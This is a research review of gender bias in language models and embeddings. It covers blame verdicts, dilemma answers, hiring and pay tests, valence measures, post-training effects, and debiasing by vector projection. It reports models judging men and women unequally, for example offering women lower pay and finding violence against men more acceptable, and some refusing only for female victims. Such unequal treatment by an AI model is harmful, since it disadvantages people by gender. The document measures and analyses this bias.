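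In the stories about close relationships, the partner's gender changed with the user's, so male users had always wronged a girlfriend and female users had always wronged a boyfriend. In the stories about public conflicts, the other person had no stated gender, and the gap was much smaller. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that the wronged person's gender matters more than the wrongdoer's. But the two sets of stories also differ in subject, so the comparison is only suggestive.

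Because Gemini-3-Pro could share the bias it was measuring, Si and colleagues repeated the scoring with GPT-5.4. The gap had the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons. Three people also compared 200 pairs of answers without knowing the user's gender, and Gemini's scores matched their majority judgement 76–83% of the time.

### Violence against women and men

Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026 whether it is acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), usually 50 times for each version of the question.

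| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 | 7.00 | 6.74 | 7.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 | 7.00 | 6.94 | 6.98 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |

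Wherever the difference between the sexes was statistically significant, the models found violence against a man more acceptable than violence against a woman. Of the other three models, Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot always chose 1, and DeepSeek V4-Flash always chose 7. These three models may still treat men and women differently elsewhere, because answers at the end of the scale can hide a difference. Gemini and Fable 5 sometimes refused to answer, but only when the victim was a woman.

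The average gap was 2.13 points for abuse and 0.78 for torture. "Abuse a woman" suggests domestic or sexual violence more strongly than "abuse a man" does, so the models may have been responding to different acts. The torture question is a fairer comparison, and only GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6 and Mistral Small 4 showed gaps of more than a point on it. Repeating one question 50 times shows only how consistently a model answers it, and a different emergency or slightly different wording could give other results.

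### Hiring and pay

In hiring tests, researchers give a model the same CV under male and female names. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, did this in Japanese, with 60 CVs in the standard Japanese format and twelve pairs of first names. Each pair matched a common male name with a common female one, and the names' final sound and character strongly indicated gender. Every candidate had the surname Sato. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs as finance managers, doctors, secretaries and nurses.

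Female names scored 0.162 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.121 to 0.203). If two scores for the same CV never differed by more than a point, the woman would have scored higher in 16 more pairs out of 100 than the man. Such a small difference matters little when one candidate is clearly better, but it could decide between two who are nearly equal.

The preference was strongest in GPT-4o (effect size 0.38), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.34), Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.31) and DeepSeek-V3 (0.15). The paper's abstract reports a significant preference in all five models, but Llama 3.3 70B's effect size of 0.07 was not significant in the basic test. The preference appeared for all four jobs and was strongest for secretaries. It nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the names, which confirms that the names caused it.

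Earlier English-language studies mostly agree. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite a study by Rozado, who tested 22 models on 70 professions and found that nearly all the models favored female candidates. They also cite an exception, a study by Sivakaminathan and Musi in which ChatGPT's evaluations reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements. A model's preference may therefore depend on how an employer describes the job.

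*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) had seven models act as hiring managers for 120 CVs. Separate questions covered how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and how much to pay them. Across the models, women were 14.46% more likely than men to be hired, and the models generally rated them as better qualified. But every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay than men on average.

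The pay gaps were mostly small. The largest was in consulting jobs, where Mistral offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men, but the gap was under 3 cents across all industries combined. One plausible cause is that the models were predicting what women typically earn. Text about real salaries contains a pay gap, and a model making that prediction will reproduce it, however highly it rates the woman. The experiments come from a 2024 thesis and used models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, so newer models may behave differently.

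### Whether men or women make better managers

In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to agree or disagree with the claim that male managers tend to be more effective than female ones, and with the same claim with the sexes reversed. They used 12 languages, varied the instructions around each claim, and scored answers from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement.

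All ten models leaned towards female managers, and the direction was the same in every language. But the lean comes almost entirely from how strongly the models rejected two claims, that men are more effective managers and that women are. GPT-5.2 always strongly disagreed with the claim about men (−2.00), while its average answer to the claim about women was "disagree" (−0.98). Guey and colleagues describe the models as partly endorsing the claim about women, but their scoring formula reverses the sign of those answers, so the positive numbers in their results mean that nine of the ten models rejected it.

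The tenth model, Llama 4 Maverick, was almost neutral about the claim that women are more effective. Its reported figures contain an error, because its two separate scores do not average to the overall score.

The difference between "disagree" and "strongly disagree" is also one of wording, because a second model sorted the answers and used "strongly" only for those with words such as "absolutely" or "completely". The study therefore shows that models reject a claim of male superiority more emphatically, which is a much weaker finding than that they believe women manage better.

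### Where the results differ in direction

Bolzoni and Capraro conclude that the direction of bias differs between models. They base this on another experiment, in which they asked models to imagine who wrote a childish sentence, such as "My favorit toy is my doll Molly!" or the same sentence about a Superman figure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 attributed stereotypically male sentences to a girl more often than stereotypically female sentences to a boy. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 did the opposite, and the other five models showed no significant difference. Claude's result was not significant without the three pairs of control sentences that stated the writer's gender.

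The models do differ in which stereotypes they break, but neither direction clearly favours boys or girls. For example, a model can associate a girl with a Superman figure without evaluating her positively. The differences therefore do not show that some models evaluate women more favourably and others men.

A test of likability provides the clearest evidence against a general preference for women. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) had 14 models read a description of someone called Alex Wilson and rate how pleasant Alex would be as a friend or acquaintance. On a scale from 1 to 7, Alex scored 5.39 when the description used "he", 5.28 when it used "she" and 5.32 when it used "they". The differences were not statistically significant.

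This test used only one description. A second test used six, each with both a male and a female name, and also showed no effect. But it compared two sets of descriptions that each contained three men and three women. If the models had rated every woman half a point higher, both sets would have gained equally and the comparison would have shown no difference. The comparison with 198 human raters has the same problem.

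Some studies find judgements that favour men. Guey and colleagues cite work by Guilbeault and others in which ChatGPT rated older male applicants as more qualified and presented women as younger and less experienced. This does not contradict the Japanese study, which used identical CVs, because a model can favour a woman's name on a finished CV and still give a woman less experience when it writes the CV.

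### Pleasantness, protection or correction

Favourable verdicts for women could have several causes. A model may associate women with pleasantness, as static embeddings do, or with a greater need for protection. Training it to avoid anything that resembles sexism may also have made it overcorrect.

Pleasantness may contribute, but the findings give little reason to think it is the main cause. If it were, models should favour a woman in any role and find her more likable. Sharma and colleagues found an advantage for women both as posters and as the other party, but it was far larger when the woman was the other party, and models found Alex Wilson no more likable as a woman.

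Protectiveness explains the difference between the roles better. Sharma and colleagues had their four models rate the other party in 15% of the stories on scales from 1 to 10. When the other party became a woman, the models rated her as more vulnerable (by 0.30 to 0.61 points), more harmed and less in control of the situation. People show a similar tendency in experiments by FeldmanHall and colleagues, cited by Bolzoni and Capraro, where participants were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman to save others. Models could have learned this tendency from human writing.

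However, the models also rated women as more reasonable and less responsible for the conflict, which is closer to approval than to protection. Higher ratings for harm, sympathy and reasonableness were the most consistent predictors of a harsher verdict on the poster, but they did not predict it in every model. The ratings also rose in many stories where the verdict stayed the same. Protectiveness explains the hiring results even less well, since a qualified applicant for a doctor's job does not obviously need protecting.

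The hiring results and the answers about managers are consistent with a learned correction for sexism. A model that has learned to avoid sexist statements would reject "men are better managers" more emphatically than the reverse, as nearly all the models in BiasLab did. It might also react more strongly to the abuse of women than to their torture, because abuse features more in public debate about sexism. In GPT-5 mini and Qwen-32B, having a woman as the other party made an especially large difference in conflicts about marriage and housework, where accusations of sexism are common. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that their hiring results may be due to overcompensation. The lower salary offers show that any such correction is incomplete, at least in older models.

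None of these studies can separate the causes, because a wronged girlfriend is at once a woman, a possible victim and a reminder of sexism. Researchers could separate them by varying power and subject matter along with gender. If protectiveness is the cause, the advantage for women should shrink in stories where the woman has more power, such as a senior surgeon in a dispute with a male trainee. A learned correction should have less effect in stories with little connection to sexism, such as two neighbours disagreeing about a fence. If women kept the same advantage in both kinds of story, and also scored higher on likability across many descriptions, pleasantness would become the more likely explanation.

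## Why the measurements disagree

The measurements disagree partly because researchers measured different quantities, used different words for men and women, and tested models at different stages of training. Experiments give each of these explanations some support. Two other explanations are still mostly conjecture. One is that hostile text about women makes some models associate "female" less strongly with pleasantness, and the other is that a masculine default distorts the tests.

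The table lists the main results.

| Representation or output | What indicates gender | More pleasant or better treated | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static embeddings from seven collections of text and speech | 13 pairs of gender terms | Women | d = 0.53 |
| GloVe and fastText, with 20,000 rated words | 8 pairs of gender terms | Women | Correlations of 0.07 and 0.14 |
| Seven static models | Popular first names | Neither, in five models | Close to zero |
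| BERT base, vectors of names in sentences | Three lists of first names | Women | d = 0.43 to 0.59 |
| ALBERT, GPT-Neo and RoBERTa | "Male" or "female" before "person" | Men | d = 0.27, 0.10 and 0.10 |
| XLNet | "Male" or "female" before "person" | Neither | d = 0.01 |
| T5 | "Male" or "female" before "person" | Women | d = 0.93 |
| BERT, word probabilities | "He" or "she" | Neither | 80.0% of positive and 78.9% of negative traits lean male |
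| Chat models, verdicts of blame | Gender of the people in a conflict | Women | Net shift of 1.7 to 5.2 percentage points |
| Chat models, scores for CVs | Japanese first names | Women | 0.16 points on a scale from 1 to 10 |
| Chat models, ratings of likability | "He" or "she" | Neither | 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7, not significant |

The sizes are on different scales, but their directions can be compared. Only one row favours men. It comes from three of the five models that Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues tested. The differences were small, but their second experiment on GPT-Neo slightly favoured "female". BERT base also favours male names when some other kinds of vector are used. There is much less evidence of models that clearly favour men than of models that favour women, so the main question is why an advantage for women appears in some tests and disappears in others.

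### Different quantities

In static embeddings, if female terms have a higher average valence than male terms, then pleasant words always lean more female than unpleasant words do. These two measurements agree because the numerator of the WEAT formula has the same value whether you compare female and male terms by valence or pleasant and unpleasant words by gender.

This is not guaranteed in a transformer. The test with "person" measures how a gender word changes the vector of a neighbouring word, and that vector may reflect only some of the gender word's associations. In this invented example, vectors have two coordinates, "home" (for home and celebration) and "status". The average pleasant word exceeds the average unpleasant word by 3 on home and by 1 on status, so a difference in valence is 3 × home + 1 × status.

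| Comparison | Home and celebration | Status | Difference in valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female terms minus male terms | 2 | −1 | 3 × 2 − 1 = 5 |
| "Person" after "female" minus "person" after "male" | 0.2 | −0.9 | 3 × 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.3 |

The value of 5 means that female terms are more pleasant than male terms, and that pleasant words lean more female than unpleasant words do. Yet adding "female" to "person" makes it less pleasant than adding "male" does. The vector for "person" reflects most of the difference in status between female and male terms, but very little of their difference in associations with home and celebration.

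No study in the table reports both quantities for the same transformer, so it is unclear how often they differ. But the choice of vector can reverse a result, as it did for first names in BERT base.

The tone of a text differs even more from the valence of a word. Zhang and colleagues point out that a text can be strongly positive or negative without being biased. A grim story about a widow has a negative tone, but it is evidence of bias only if the model would write a less grim one about a widower.

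### Different words for men and women

Changing only the words that represent gender can nearly eliminate the association between women and positive words. In the most direct test of word choice so far, Rozado found this association in most of seven static models when he used gender terms, but it nearly vanished in five of them when he used first names.

The phrase "female person" may also affect the results. It is marked, the linguistic term for a form that signals a special case, because English speakers normally say "woman". But "male person" is just as unusual, so the oddness of the phrases cannot by itself explain a difference between the sexes. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues did not compare the two phrases with "woman" and "man", so the effect of this wording is untested.

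An experiment in Dutch shows how much marking can matter. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a BERT model on 508 Dutch books and found a gender direction in its vectors. They gave the model sentences such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" ("The woman is a plumber") and checked whether the vector for the job was on the female or the male side. Many Dutch job titles have a general form and a female form with a suffix, such as "verpleger" and "verpleegster" for a nurse.

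| Sentences about women | General form on the female side | Female form on the female side |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs held mostly by men | 9% | 83% |
| Jobs held mostly by women | 60% | 97% |

The word "woman" earlier in the sentence was rarely enough to put the general form on the female side for jobs held mostly by men. Stereotypes also mattered. When a man had a job held mostly by women, the general form often ended up on the female side, and the vectors for such jobs were on the male side only 40% of the time.

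If English models have the same weakness, "female" may affect "person" too little for the test to detect how differently a model represents women and men. This could explain why the differences in GPT-Neo and RoBERTa were only 0.10. But the Dutch model is small, the experiment did not measure pleasantness, and job titles have stronger gender associations than "person" does.

The rest of the sentence also affects the measurement, and a weak association is more likely to change direction when the wording changes. *Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models* (2021) concludes that gender bias in generated text was minor and depended heavily on the context in the prompt, while bias concerning religion and disability was strong and persisted across contexts. Similarly, the five models in the 2023 study gave conflicting results for "male" and "female" but consistent results for "cisgender" and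 "transgender".

Ethnicity can also change the result. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) measured the valence of six groups in three models that match images with text. White men and White women had almost the same standardized scores (0.44 and 0.45). Black women scored slightly lower than Black men (−1.43 and −1.31), and Asian women had the highest score (1.21). A study of these models could therefore find an advantage for women, a small disadvantage or no difference, depending on which women and men it compared.

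### The masculine default

Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, tested whether the concept of a person is closer to men than to women. They used fastText vectors trained on more than 630 billion words from the web to compare 30 words for people, such as "someone" and "humanity", with 38 words for women and 36 for men. The words for people were closer to the words for men (d = 0.465). The result was similar when they left out words such as "man" and "he", which writers sometimes use for people in general.

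Words for traits also leaned male, with effect sizes of 0.286 for a list of 538 traits and 0.194 for another list of 178. These vectors were trained on the same 2017 web crawl as the fastText vectors in which pleasant words lean slightly female. An embedding trained on web text can therefore place words for people in general closer to words for men, and pleasant words closer to words for women.

A masculine default explains why some counts, such as that of BERT's positive traits, seem to favour men. It cannot explain WEAT results, because an association with men that all the attribute words share cancels out in that test.

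But the default can make a test more sensitive to the choice of words. Bailey and colleagues found that words for men were about equally close to stereotypically male and stereotypically female traits, while words for women were closer to the stereotypically female ones (d = 0.34). A second list of traits gave the same pattern, though the difference for women was only just significant on both lists. If this is right, adding words such as "gentle" to the pleasant list would raise the valence of female terms more than male terms, but adding "brave" would not raise male terms by a similar amount.

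The default might also affect the phrases ending in "person". If "person" already suggests a man, "male" adds little information and "female" adds more, so "female" should move the vector further. This would explain how far the vector moves, but not whether it moves towards pleasantness or unpleasantness. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues could not separate the effect of "male" from that of "female" because every phrase in their main experiment contained one of the two words. Including phrases with neither word would show how far each one moves the vector for "person".

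Guilbeault and Desikan found a related pattern in static and transformer models, in which more abstract terms lean male. The correlation between a term's male lean and its concreteness averaged −0.174 and was negative in all 12 models. It was weaker for single words alone, at −0.085. After they controlled for valence, arousal, dominance, word frequency, part of speech and several other properties, the association remained in 11 of the 12 models, with an average coefficient of −0.099.

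The association between men and abstractness is therefore not just a by-product of pleasantness. The association between women and pleasantness could still be a by-product of abstractness, because Guilbeault and Desikan did not report whether it remains after controlling for abstractness. Both associations are weak and similar in size, so a test's result could reverse if its pleasant words were much more abstract than its unpleasant ones.

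Guilbeault and Desikan also suggest why abstract words lean male. They collected more than 11 million images from Google searches for about 40,000 words, and found that 67% of the faces were male. Faces appeared in 12.8% of the images for the most abstract words and 10.1% of the images for the most concrete ones. If images of abstract ideas show people more often, and most of those people are men, abstract ideas will become associated with men even if nobody considers them masculine.

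Part of the default in static embeddings may come from the algorithm, since Valentini and Fernandez Slezak found that frequent words tended to lean male even in shuffled text. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) reports another test that varied how often "he" appeared in the training text while keeping "she" almost constant. When "he" appeared more often, frequent words leaned more male and rare words leaned more female. These shifts occurred whether people considered the words masculine, feminine or neutral, and could reverse the order of words on the gender scale. But frequency does not explain the findings about abstractness, because controlling for it left the correlation for single words almost unchanged.

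### Hostile and sexual text about women

Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest that negative portrayals of women in training text led three of their models to associate "male" more strongly with pleasantness. As evidence, they cite Birhane and colleagues (2021), who found misogyny in datasets of captioned images.

However, in GloVe, pleasant words are slightly closer to female words than to male ones, even though slurs and pornographic terms are also near female words. Blaming hostile text therefore requires explaining why it would outweigh the pleasant text in three transformers but not in GloVe.

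The five models' training data provide a rough test of this explanation. T5 learned from a filtered web crawl called C4, whose developers removed every page containing a word from a list of obscene terms. T5 is also the model in which "female" was much more pleasant than "male," as the explanation predicts. But ALBERT, RoBERTa and XLNet all learned from Wikipedia and the same collection of books, and ALBERT's additional text came from the other two models' training data. Despite this overlap, the results ranged from a small advantage for "male" in ALBERT to no difference in XLNet. T5 also differs from the other models in architecture and training tasks, so the filter may have had nothing to do with its result.

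If hostile text strongly influenced models, they might also complete sentences about women more offensively than sentences about men. *Out of Sight Out of Mind, Out of Sight Out of Mind* (2025) reports results from HONEST, a test of how often models use hurtful words to complete sentences about people. The table shows the percentages for four models in US English.

| Model | Women | Men | Nonbinary people |
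|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7B | 26.0 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.0 | 23.0 | 26.6 |
| Flan-T5 base | 6.2 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Three of the four models produced hurtful completions equally often for women and men. The fourth, Flan-T5, produced them slightly more often for women, although "female" was the more pleasant word in T5, a related model. All four models produced hurtful completions most often for nonbinary people. These results don't support the explanation, but they don't rule out an effect on valence, since text can make a word less pleasant without making models insult people.

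In the 131 CLIP models that Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues tested, bias depended more on the training dataset than on a model's size or architecture. This shows that training text matters, but it doesn't show that hostile text about women causes the bias. To test that, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without such text.

### How the association changes during training

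The models of the 2023 study learned mostly by predicting missing or following words. Chat models go through further stages, known together as post-training, which could change how they describe men and women. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, studied four successive versions of OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters:

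- the base model, which has only learned to predict text
- the model after supervised fine-tuning on about 2.1 million example instructions and answers
- the model after direct preference optimisation
- the final model, after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Each version wrote short stories about workers in 15 occupations, with and without a university education. The prompt either stated the worker's gender or left the model to choose it. Programs then scored each sentence for sentiment and regard.

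The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher stories about women scored than stories about men. The figures for the later versions are the base model's gap plus the reported changes.

| Version | Sentiment, gender stated | Sentiment, gender chosen by model | Regard, gender stated | Regard, gender chosen by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.51 | −0.11 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
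| Preference optimisation | 0.40 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.44 | −0.23 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

When the prompt stated the gender, the base model presented women slightly more favourably, but its stories about women and men had almost the same tone. After fine-tuning, the stories were less positive for both sexes, but sentiment fell by 1.35 standard deviations for men and only 0.89 for women. This left the stories about women clearly more positive than those about men, with a gap about as large as the overall gap between workers with and without a university education (0.48).

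The gap in regard changed significantly only after preference optimisation, and it was small compared with the differences between occupations. Regard for teachers, for example, was 2.15 standard deviations higher than regard for mechanics.

These results make post-training a plausible reason why chat models favour women more consistently than older models. But the base model cannot follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it the opening of a story to continue and gave the other versions an instruction. This difference in prompts could explain some of the change after fine-tuning. The later versions all received the same prompts, and the gap in sentiment changed little between them.

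When the model chose the gender, post-training moved the sentiment gap in men's favour. If post-training had simply strengthened the model's association between women and pleasantness, stories about women should have become relatively more positive in this setting too. The model may instead be responding to an explicit mention of gender in the prompt, which fits a learned correction for sexism better than a general association between women and pleasantness.

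This evidence is only suggestive, because a model that chooses the gender itself may choose women for different kinds of stories. The changes in regard also did not differ significantly between the settings.

Post-training also made the model more likely to write about women. The odds that a worker was female were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning and 3.14 times the base model's in the final model. In a preliminary check of 84 occupations, even the base model wrote about women more often than US employment figures would suggest for nearly all of them. So a masculine default in web text does not mean that a newer model will write about men by default.

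How often the fine-tuning data mention women does not explain these changes. Female words such as "she" and "mother" were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the selected occupations referred to men. The cause may instead be what the example answers say about women, but Gadhia and colleagues did not test this.

They also did not study checkpoints from during pretraining. They cite a study by Thaler and colleagues of an older OLMo model, which found that the base model's output exaggerated the links between gender and occupation in its pretraining text. Instruction tuning made the representation of women and men somewhat more even but preserved the stereotypes about jobs. That study did not measure associations between gender and pleasantness, so it is still unclear when they first appear.

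### Whether internal measures predict behaviour

Embedding tests and chat tests could also disagree because a model's vectors don't reliably predict its behavior. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021) compared bias in static embeddings with bias in the systems built on them. They trained hundreds of models and found no correlation that held across tasks and languages.

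Later studies of newer models reached similar conclusions. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues cite Cao and colleagues, who found only a weak correlation between the two kinds of measure in contextual models. They also cite Steed and colleagues, who found that reducing a model's internal bias before fine-tuning did little to prevent discriminatory results afterwards. The models in these studies had further training for a particular task, and the new data may have added other associations.

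Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues therefore tested models without training them further. For each photograph of a face, they measured how much closer its vector was to those of 25 very positive words than to those of 25 very negative ones. They then had the model retrieve the 500 best-matching words from a list of about 20,000 and averaged the human pleasantness ratings of those words. The model tended to retrieve more pleasant words for faces whose vectors were closer to the positive words, with an average correlation of 0.81. Across all 114 analyses, which included retrieving images from text, the average correlation was 0.83.

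This link is much stronger than in the earlier studies, but retrieval is unusually easy to predict because these models retrieve words by comparing vectors, which is also how the researchers measured valence. A chat model's answer depends on many further steps of computation. The correlations were also calculated across individual faces within a group, such as Black women, so they do not show whether a model with a larger gap in valence between women and men also treats the two groups more unequally.

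The evidence from language models without such a built-in link is mixed. An and colleagues found moderate links between names' vectors and occupational bias, while Bai and colleagues found that word pairings predicted GPT-4's decisions better than embeddings did. Berg and Kaiser's steering experiments show that valence vectors can change a model's preferences, but don't show whether those vectors affect how it treats men and women.

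A weak link between vectors and behaviour could explain why XLNet shows no difference between "male" and "female" while chat models excuse women more often than men. It could also explain the opposite pattern, so this explanation is hard to test when the two results come from different models. Three of the four models in Sharma and colleagues' study of blame have open weights, so researchers could measure the valence of gender terms in those models and many others, then check whether the models with the largest advantage for female terms also favour women most when they assign blame.

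## Removing the association from a model's representations

Researchers can edit a model's vectors so that male and female terms are, on average, equally associated with pleasantness. The best-understood methods erase the average difference between the two groups, which also removes information a model needs, such as the fact that "sister" is female. Most tests of these methods concern occupations and other stereotypes. In the most direct test on pleasantness, removing one gender direction from a static embedding brought male and female names only 27% to 40% closer together.

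### The difference to remove

Suppose μ_f is the average vector of the female terms, μ_m is the average vector of the male terms, and u is a valence direction, such as the one Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues took from a classifier. The valence gap is

gap = (μ_f − μ_m) · u / |u|.

The two averages can differ in many ways, but only the part of the difference that lies along u counts towards the gap.

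In an invented example with two dimensions, the second axis is valence. "Male" is at (−1, 0.1) and "female" is at (1, 0.5), so the valence gap is 0.4. The whole difference between them is (2, 0.4). Scaled to a length of 1, it gives a gender direction g of about (0.98, 0.20). One way to close the gap is to subtract each vector's component along g:

v′ = v − (v · g) g.

This moves both words to about (−0.06, 0.29), which removes the gap but also everything else that distinguished them. A narrower edit changes only the valence coordinate, setting it to 0.3 for both.

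| Edit | "Male" | "Female" | Valence gap | Gender information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0.1) | (1, 0.5) | 0.4 | Kept |
| Erase the whole difference | (−0.06, 0.29) | (−0.06, 0.29) | 0 | Lost |
| Set valence to 0.3 | (−1, 0.3) | (1, 0.3) | 0 | Kept |

With more dimensions, the formula for the narrower edit is

v′ = v + (c − v · û) û,

where û is the valence direction scaled to a length of 1 and c is the chosen valence.

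This edit needs a list of gender terms, and any term missing from the list keeps its old valence. Applying one rule to the whole vocabulary avoids the need for a list. In the example, subtracting 0.2 times the first coordinate from the second moves "male" and "female" to the same places as the narrower edit does, and leaves "love" at (0, 1) unchanged. But "gentle", at (0.5, 0.8), would drop to a valence of 0.7 because it leans female.

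*Interpretable Debiasing of Vectorized Language Representations with Iterative Orthogonalization* (Aboagye, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) presents a method with the same aim. It finds the directions for two concepts and puts them at right angles, so the vectors keep both concepts but no longer correlate them.

The value 0.3 is also a choice, since the gap would also close if both words were set to 0.5, which makes "male" more pleasant, or to 0.1, which makes "female" less pleasant. Calado (2025), in *Some Myths About Bias*, criticizes methods that treat bias as a single quantity to balance between two symmetrical genders, because they hide the differences between stereotypes, slurs and underrepresentation. In GloVe, for example, "girls" is close to sexual slurs, and it could stay close to them even if female and male terms had the same average valence.

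### Projecting out a gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, applied projection to word2vec vectors for about 26,000 words. After finding the gender direction, they made two changes. "Neutralizing" subtracts the gender component from the vectors of words that should have no gender, such as "nurse", and rescales those vectors to length 1. "Equalizing" adjusts the vectors of pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only in their gender components, which are equal and opposite.

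Every neutralized word is then exactly as similar to one member of an equalized pair as to the other. If researchers neutralize all the pleasant and unpleasant words and equalize "woman" and "man", a WEAT on this pair must show no difference in valence. Neutralizing achieves this by moving the pleasant words. In the two-dimensional example, it would move "love" from (0, 1) to about (−0.19, 0.96) before rescaling. At that position, the dot product of "love" with both "male" and "female" is 0.29.

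Bolukbasi and colleagues tested their method on analogies and occupations. Most raters found 19% of the top 150 analogies stereotypical before the edit and 6% after it. The original vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the edited ones with "physician". Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogies hardly changed.

The method depends on a list of words that should keep their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 from dictionary definitions and used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* warns that projecting every word, including those on the list, can break legitimate analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". According to *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2020), projecting every word should leave "he" and "she" in almost the same place, but "man" and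 "woman" further apart because "man" has extra senses, as in "oh man".

Even with a list, the edit can affect gendered words. *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2019) found that Bolukbasi and colleagues' method shifted these words towards the male end in GloVe. Its own method reduced the gender lean of stereotyped words and left that of gendered words almost unchanged.

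Sutton and colleagues ran the most direct test of projection on gender and pleasantness. They tried five pairs of pronouns and chose the difference between "himself" and "herself" as their gender direction, because removing it brought other male and female words closest together. They removed this direction from their GloVe vectors and repeated their comparison of names with emotion words. The distance between the two groups of names shrank by 27% for the names from the original WEAT and by 40% for a longer list. When they compared the names with work and family words, it shrank by 37.5% for the original names and 66% for the longer list.

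This distance combines closeness to positive words with closeness to negative words, so it is not quite the valence gap. If male names were closer than female names to both kinds of word by the same amount, the distance would be above zero but the valence gap would be zero. The original difference in pleasantness was also small. The test still shows that much of the difference between male and female names lies outside a direction built from one pair of pronouns.

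### Projection for whole sentences

Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, extended projection to BERT and ELMo. They took sentences from Wikipedia, Reddit, film reviews and other sources, and swapped words such as "he" and "she" to create male and female versions. They then found the main directions along which the sentence vectors varied within each gender's set. Finally, they subtracted each sentence vector's components along those directions, much as VAST removes dominant components.

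The edit makes the final sentence vector perpendicular to the chosen directions. It changes only this vector, so it can affect a classifier that uses the vector but not the model's earlier computations.

The six tests covered careers, mathematics and science, but not pleasantness. BERT's average effect size, ignoring direction, fell from 0.354 to 0.256, though one of the six effects reversed direction and grew larger, from 0.108 to −0.437. Most effects in ELMo barely changed.

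The edit reduced BERT's accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative from 92.7% to 89.1%. Liang and colleagues suggest that the sentiment labels in such data correlate with gender. If so, removing gender could also remove some information about valence. But ELMo's accuracy rose slightly, from 89.6% to 90.0%, so the evidence for this is weak.

### Recovering gender after projection

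Removing the gender direction does not remove all information about gender. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined the vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had edited. They selected words that had leaned strongly male or female before the edit, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. They tried to recover each word's original lean from its edited vector.

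| Test | Accuracy before the edit | Accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting 1,000 words into two clusters | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Training a classifier on 1,000 words and testing it on 4,000 others | 98.3% | 88.9% |

Recovery was possible because the edit hardly changed how similar these words were to each other. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Female names also remained significantly associated with family and the arts. Gonen and Goldberg found similar problems in a version of GloVe whose developers had tried to confine gender to one coordinate during training.

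Closing the valence gap does not require making gender unrecoverable, but the gap could reappear after the edit. If "female" and "male" have the same valence coordinate but "female" is still near "lovely" and "wedding", a classifier or a later layer of a transformer could use the other coordinates to predict that "female" is more pleasant. Researchers could check for this by training a new valence direction on different pleasant and unpleasant words after the edit.

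### Repeated nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, partly answered the objection by learning which directions to remove. Their method trains a linear classifier to predict whether a word leans male or female. If w is the direction the classifier uses, the edit is

x′ = x − [(w · x) / (w · w)] w.

The edited vectors lie in the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors that have no component along w, so the classifier can no longer predict gender from them. Another classifier may still be able to predict it using a different direction, so the method trains a new classifier on the edited vectors and repeats the process until no linear classifier predicts gender better than chance.

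After 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, the accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 100% to 49.3%. Accuracy was 54.4% after removing ten learned directions, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions from hand-picked pairs such as "woman" and "man". The edited vectors also no longer formed male and female clusters, and the associations of names with careers, mathematics and science were no longer significant.

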